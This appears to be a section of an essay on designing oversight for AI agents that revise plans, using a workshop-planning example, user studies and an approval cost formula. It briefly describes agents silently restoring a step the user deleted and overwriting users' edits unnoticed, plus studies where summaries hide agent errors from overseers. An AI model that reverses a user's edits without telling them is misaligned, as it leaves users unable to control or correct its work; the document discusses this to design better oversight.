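Silent repair makes sense for details the user has no reason to judge, such as reloading a page that timed out. Some of the six people who tried an early version of Plover complained about too much information. One found the execution panel overwhelming, and another compared the record of the agent's actions to debugging logs. *Plan-Then-Execute* also offers some support for not involving users. Its agent got 54% of tasks right with no user involvement and 56% when users were involved in both planning and execution, but the difference was not statistically significant.

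But an agent can't decide what to hide by counting changed steps, because restoring the deleted venue booking counts the same as asking for the address of the company's room. Some Cursor users found out that their edits had been lost only when they saw the agent's work, and the user planning the workshop would learn about a silently restored booking the same way.

An agent can also combine the policies by handling familiar situations itself and pausing at new ones. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried part of this in *DoubleAgents*, with an agent that invites speakers to a seminar series. The agent proposes a plan, shows which of the user's written rules it is following, and waits for approval. If a speaker asks to appear by video and no rule covers this, it asks the user and turns the answer into a new rule. On 100 test messages, it judged correctly whether to ask 93% of the time with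 both examples and the rules, and 79% of the time with neither.

Ten people used the system in simulations on two consecutive days. Their comfort with letting it write emails rose from about 5.7 to almost 6.8 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it send emails stayed lower, rising from about 3 to 4.3, and they remained especially reluctant to let it send requests for clarification unchecked. These ratings don't measure how many errors users caught, but they suggest that users want more say over actions that reach other people.

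The pauses also changed how participants paid attention. One said they now skimmed the other features because the system would flag anything it was unsure about. This saves effort when the flags are reliable, but it also makes the user more likely to miss a problem that the agent doesn't flag.

### What the user needs to see

Suppose the user has deleted "Book a venue" (step 4) and rewritten step 5 as "Order lunch from the canteen". The agent has finished steps 1 to 3 and chosen 12 May. It then learns that another team has the company's room that day, although the room is free on 19 May, and that the canteen can't serve all 45 guests. A useful comparison could look like this:

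| Change from the user's edited plan | Reason | Effect on the user's edits | Effect on finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Added:** A. Reserve the company's room for 19 May | The room calendar shows another booking on 12 May | Keeps the deletion of "Book a venue" | Replaces the date from step 2; the venue shortlist from step 3 is no longer needed |
| **Changed:** 5. "Order lunch from the canteen" becomes "Book a caterer to deliver to the company's room" | The canteen serves groups of up to 40 | **Replaces the user's wording** | None |
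| **Same wording, new details:** 6. Draft the invitation | The draft now needs the company's room and 19 May | None | None; the agent has not written it yet |
| **Same wording, new details:** 8. Book hotel rooms from the replies | Guests will now need rooms for 19 May | None | None |

The table can omit step 7 because it only sends the drafted invitation. Steps 6 and 8 need rows even though their wording is unchanged, because the user might otherwise miss that the hotel booking is now for a different night.

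The first column has to start from the version the user edited, because a comparison with the agent's original plan would not show that the venue booking had been restored. Comparing each proposal only with the previous plan can also hide earlier changes. Once the user accepts the new caterer, the canteen is no longer in the current plan, so the next comparison won't show it. The software therefore needs a separate list of the user's edits and what happened to each one.

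The people who tried Plover's early version had trouble with several details of its comparison:

- One thought that the proposed plan was a list of additions to the current one.
- Another found some of the labels inaccurate and struggled to compare plans because the step numbers had changed.
- A third couldn't tell "Added" from "Changed" and wanted to alter one step without accepting the whole new plan.
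- Others found it tiring to open or review every step, and one of them asked for a short summary.

The table above avoids the numbering problem by keeping the old numbers and giving the new step a letter. The software could also let the user accept some changes and reject others, but it would have to group changes that depend on each other. For example, if the user rejected 19 May but kept the room reservation for that date, the plan wouldn't work. The user can choose the caterer separately, as long as the agent updates the delivery date.

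Short explanations can mislead as well as help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions. Summaries were shorter but could hide errors. A redesigned display raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. Each reason in the workshop comparison should therefore link to something the user can check, such as the room calendar or the canteen's terms. A fluent paragraph about why 19 May is the best choice would be harder to verify.

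Software can do some of the checking before it involves the user. For example, He and colleagues suggest previewing how a revision would change the connections between steps and warning the user about disconnected steps or mismatched inputs. In the workshop plan, such a check could find that the caterer has no delivery address. The user could then concentrate on questions that software can't answer, such as whether moving the workshop by a week is acceptable.

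### When approval is worth its cost

The rule below is a conclusion from this evidence, and none of the studies tested it. An agent should wait for approval if doing so is likely to prevent more harm than it costs. Compared with showing the revision and continuing, waiting is worthwhile when

*p* · (*q*ₐ − *q*ₙ) · *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the revision contains something the user would reject, and *L* is the extra loss from discovering it too late. The chance that the user catches it in time is *q*ₐ if the agent waits and *q*ₙ if it only posts a notice. The loss from waiting is *c*, including the user's time and any delay to the work.

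Suppose waiting costs one minute, the user would catch 60% of mistakes when asked for approval, and a notice would catch 20%. With these and the other made-up values in the table, four revisions to the workshop plan give different answers:

| Revision | *p* | *L* | Expected saving from waiting | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the greeting in the draft | 5% | 2 minutes | 0.04 minutes | No |
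| Add "ask for the room's address" | 5% | 5 minutes | 0.1 minutes | No |
| Replace the canteen with a caterer | 50% | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Send the invitation immediately instead of holding it for review | 5% | 120 minutes | 2.4 minutes | Yes |

The agent needs approval for the caterer because the user has already chosen the canteen and may well object. The invitation is less likely to contain a mistake, but a correction would have to reach 45 people. An agent should therefore wait for approval when a revision reverses or alters a user's edit, adds or brings forward an action that would be hard to undo, or undoes finished work that other people rely on.

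Unnecessary approval requests can make a useful check take more time than it saves. If a series of trivial approvals reduced the user's chance of catching a mistake from 60% to 25%, waiting for approval before sending the invitation would save only 0.3 minutes on average, less time than it takes. The agent would then do better to make fewer trivial requests than to drop the check on the invitation.

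Most other revisions need only a notice, provided it reaches the user before the changed step runs. The agent should make a repair silently only if it is a detail, such as a retry, that leaves the plan's steps, inputs and effects unchanged. In the workshop example, the agent would ask whether the workshop can move to 19 May and whether an outside caterer can replace the canteen. It could list the resulting updates to the invitation and the hotel booking beneath the first question without asking about them separately.
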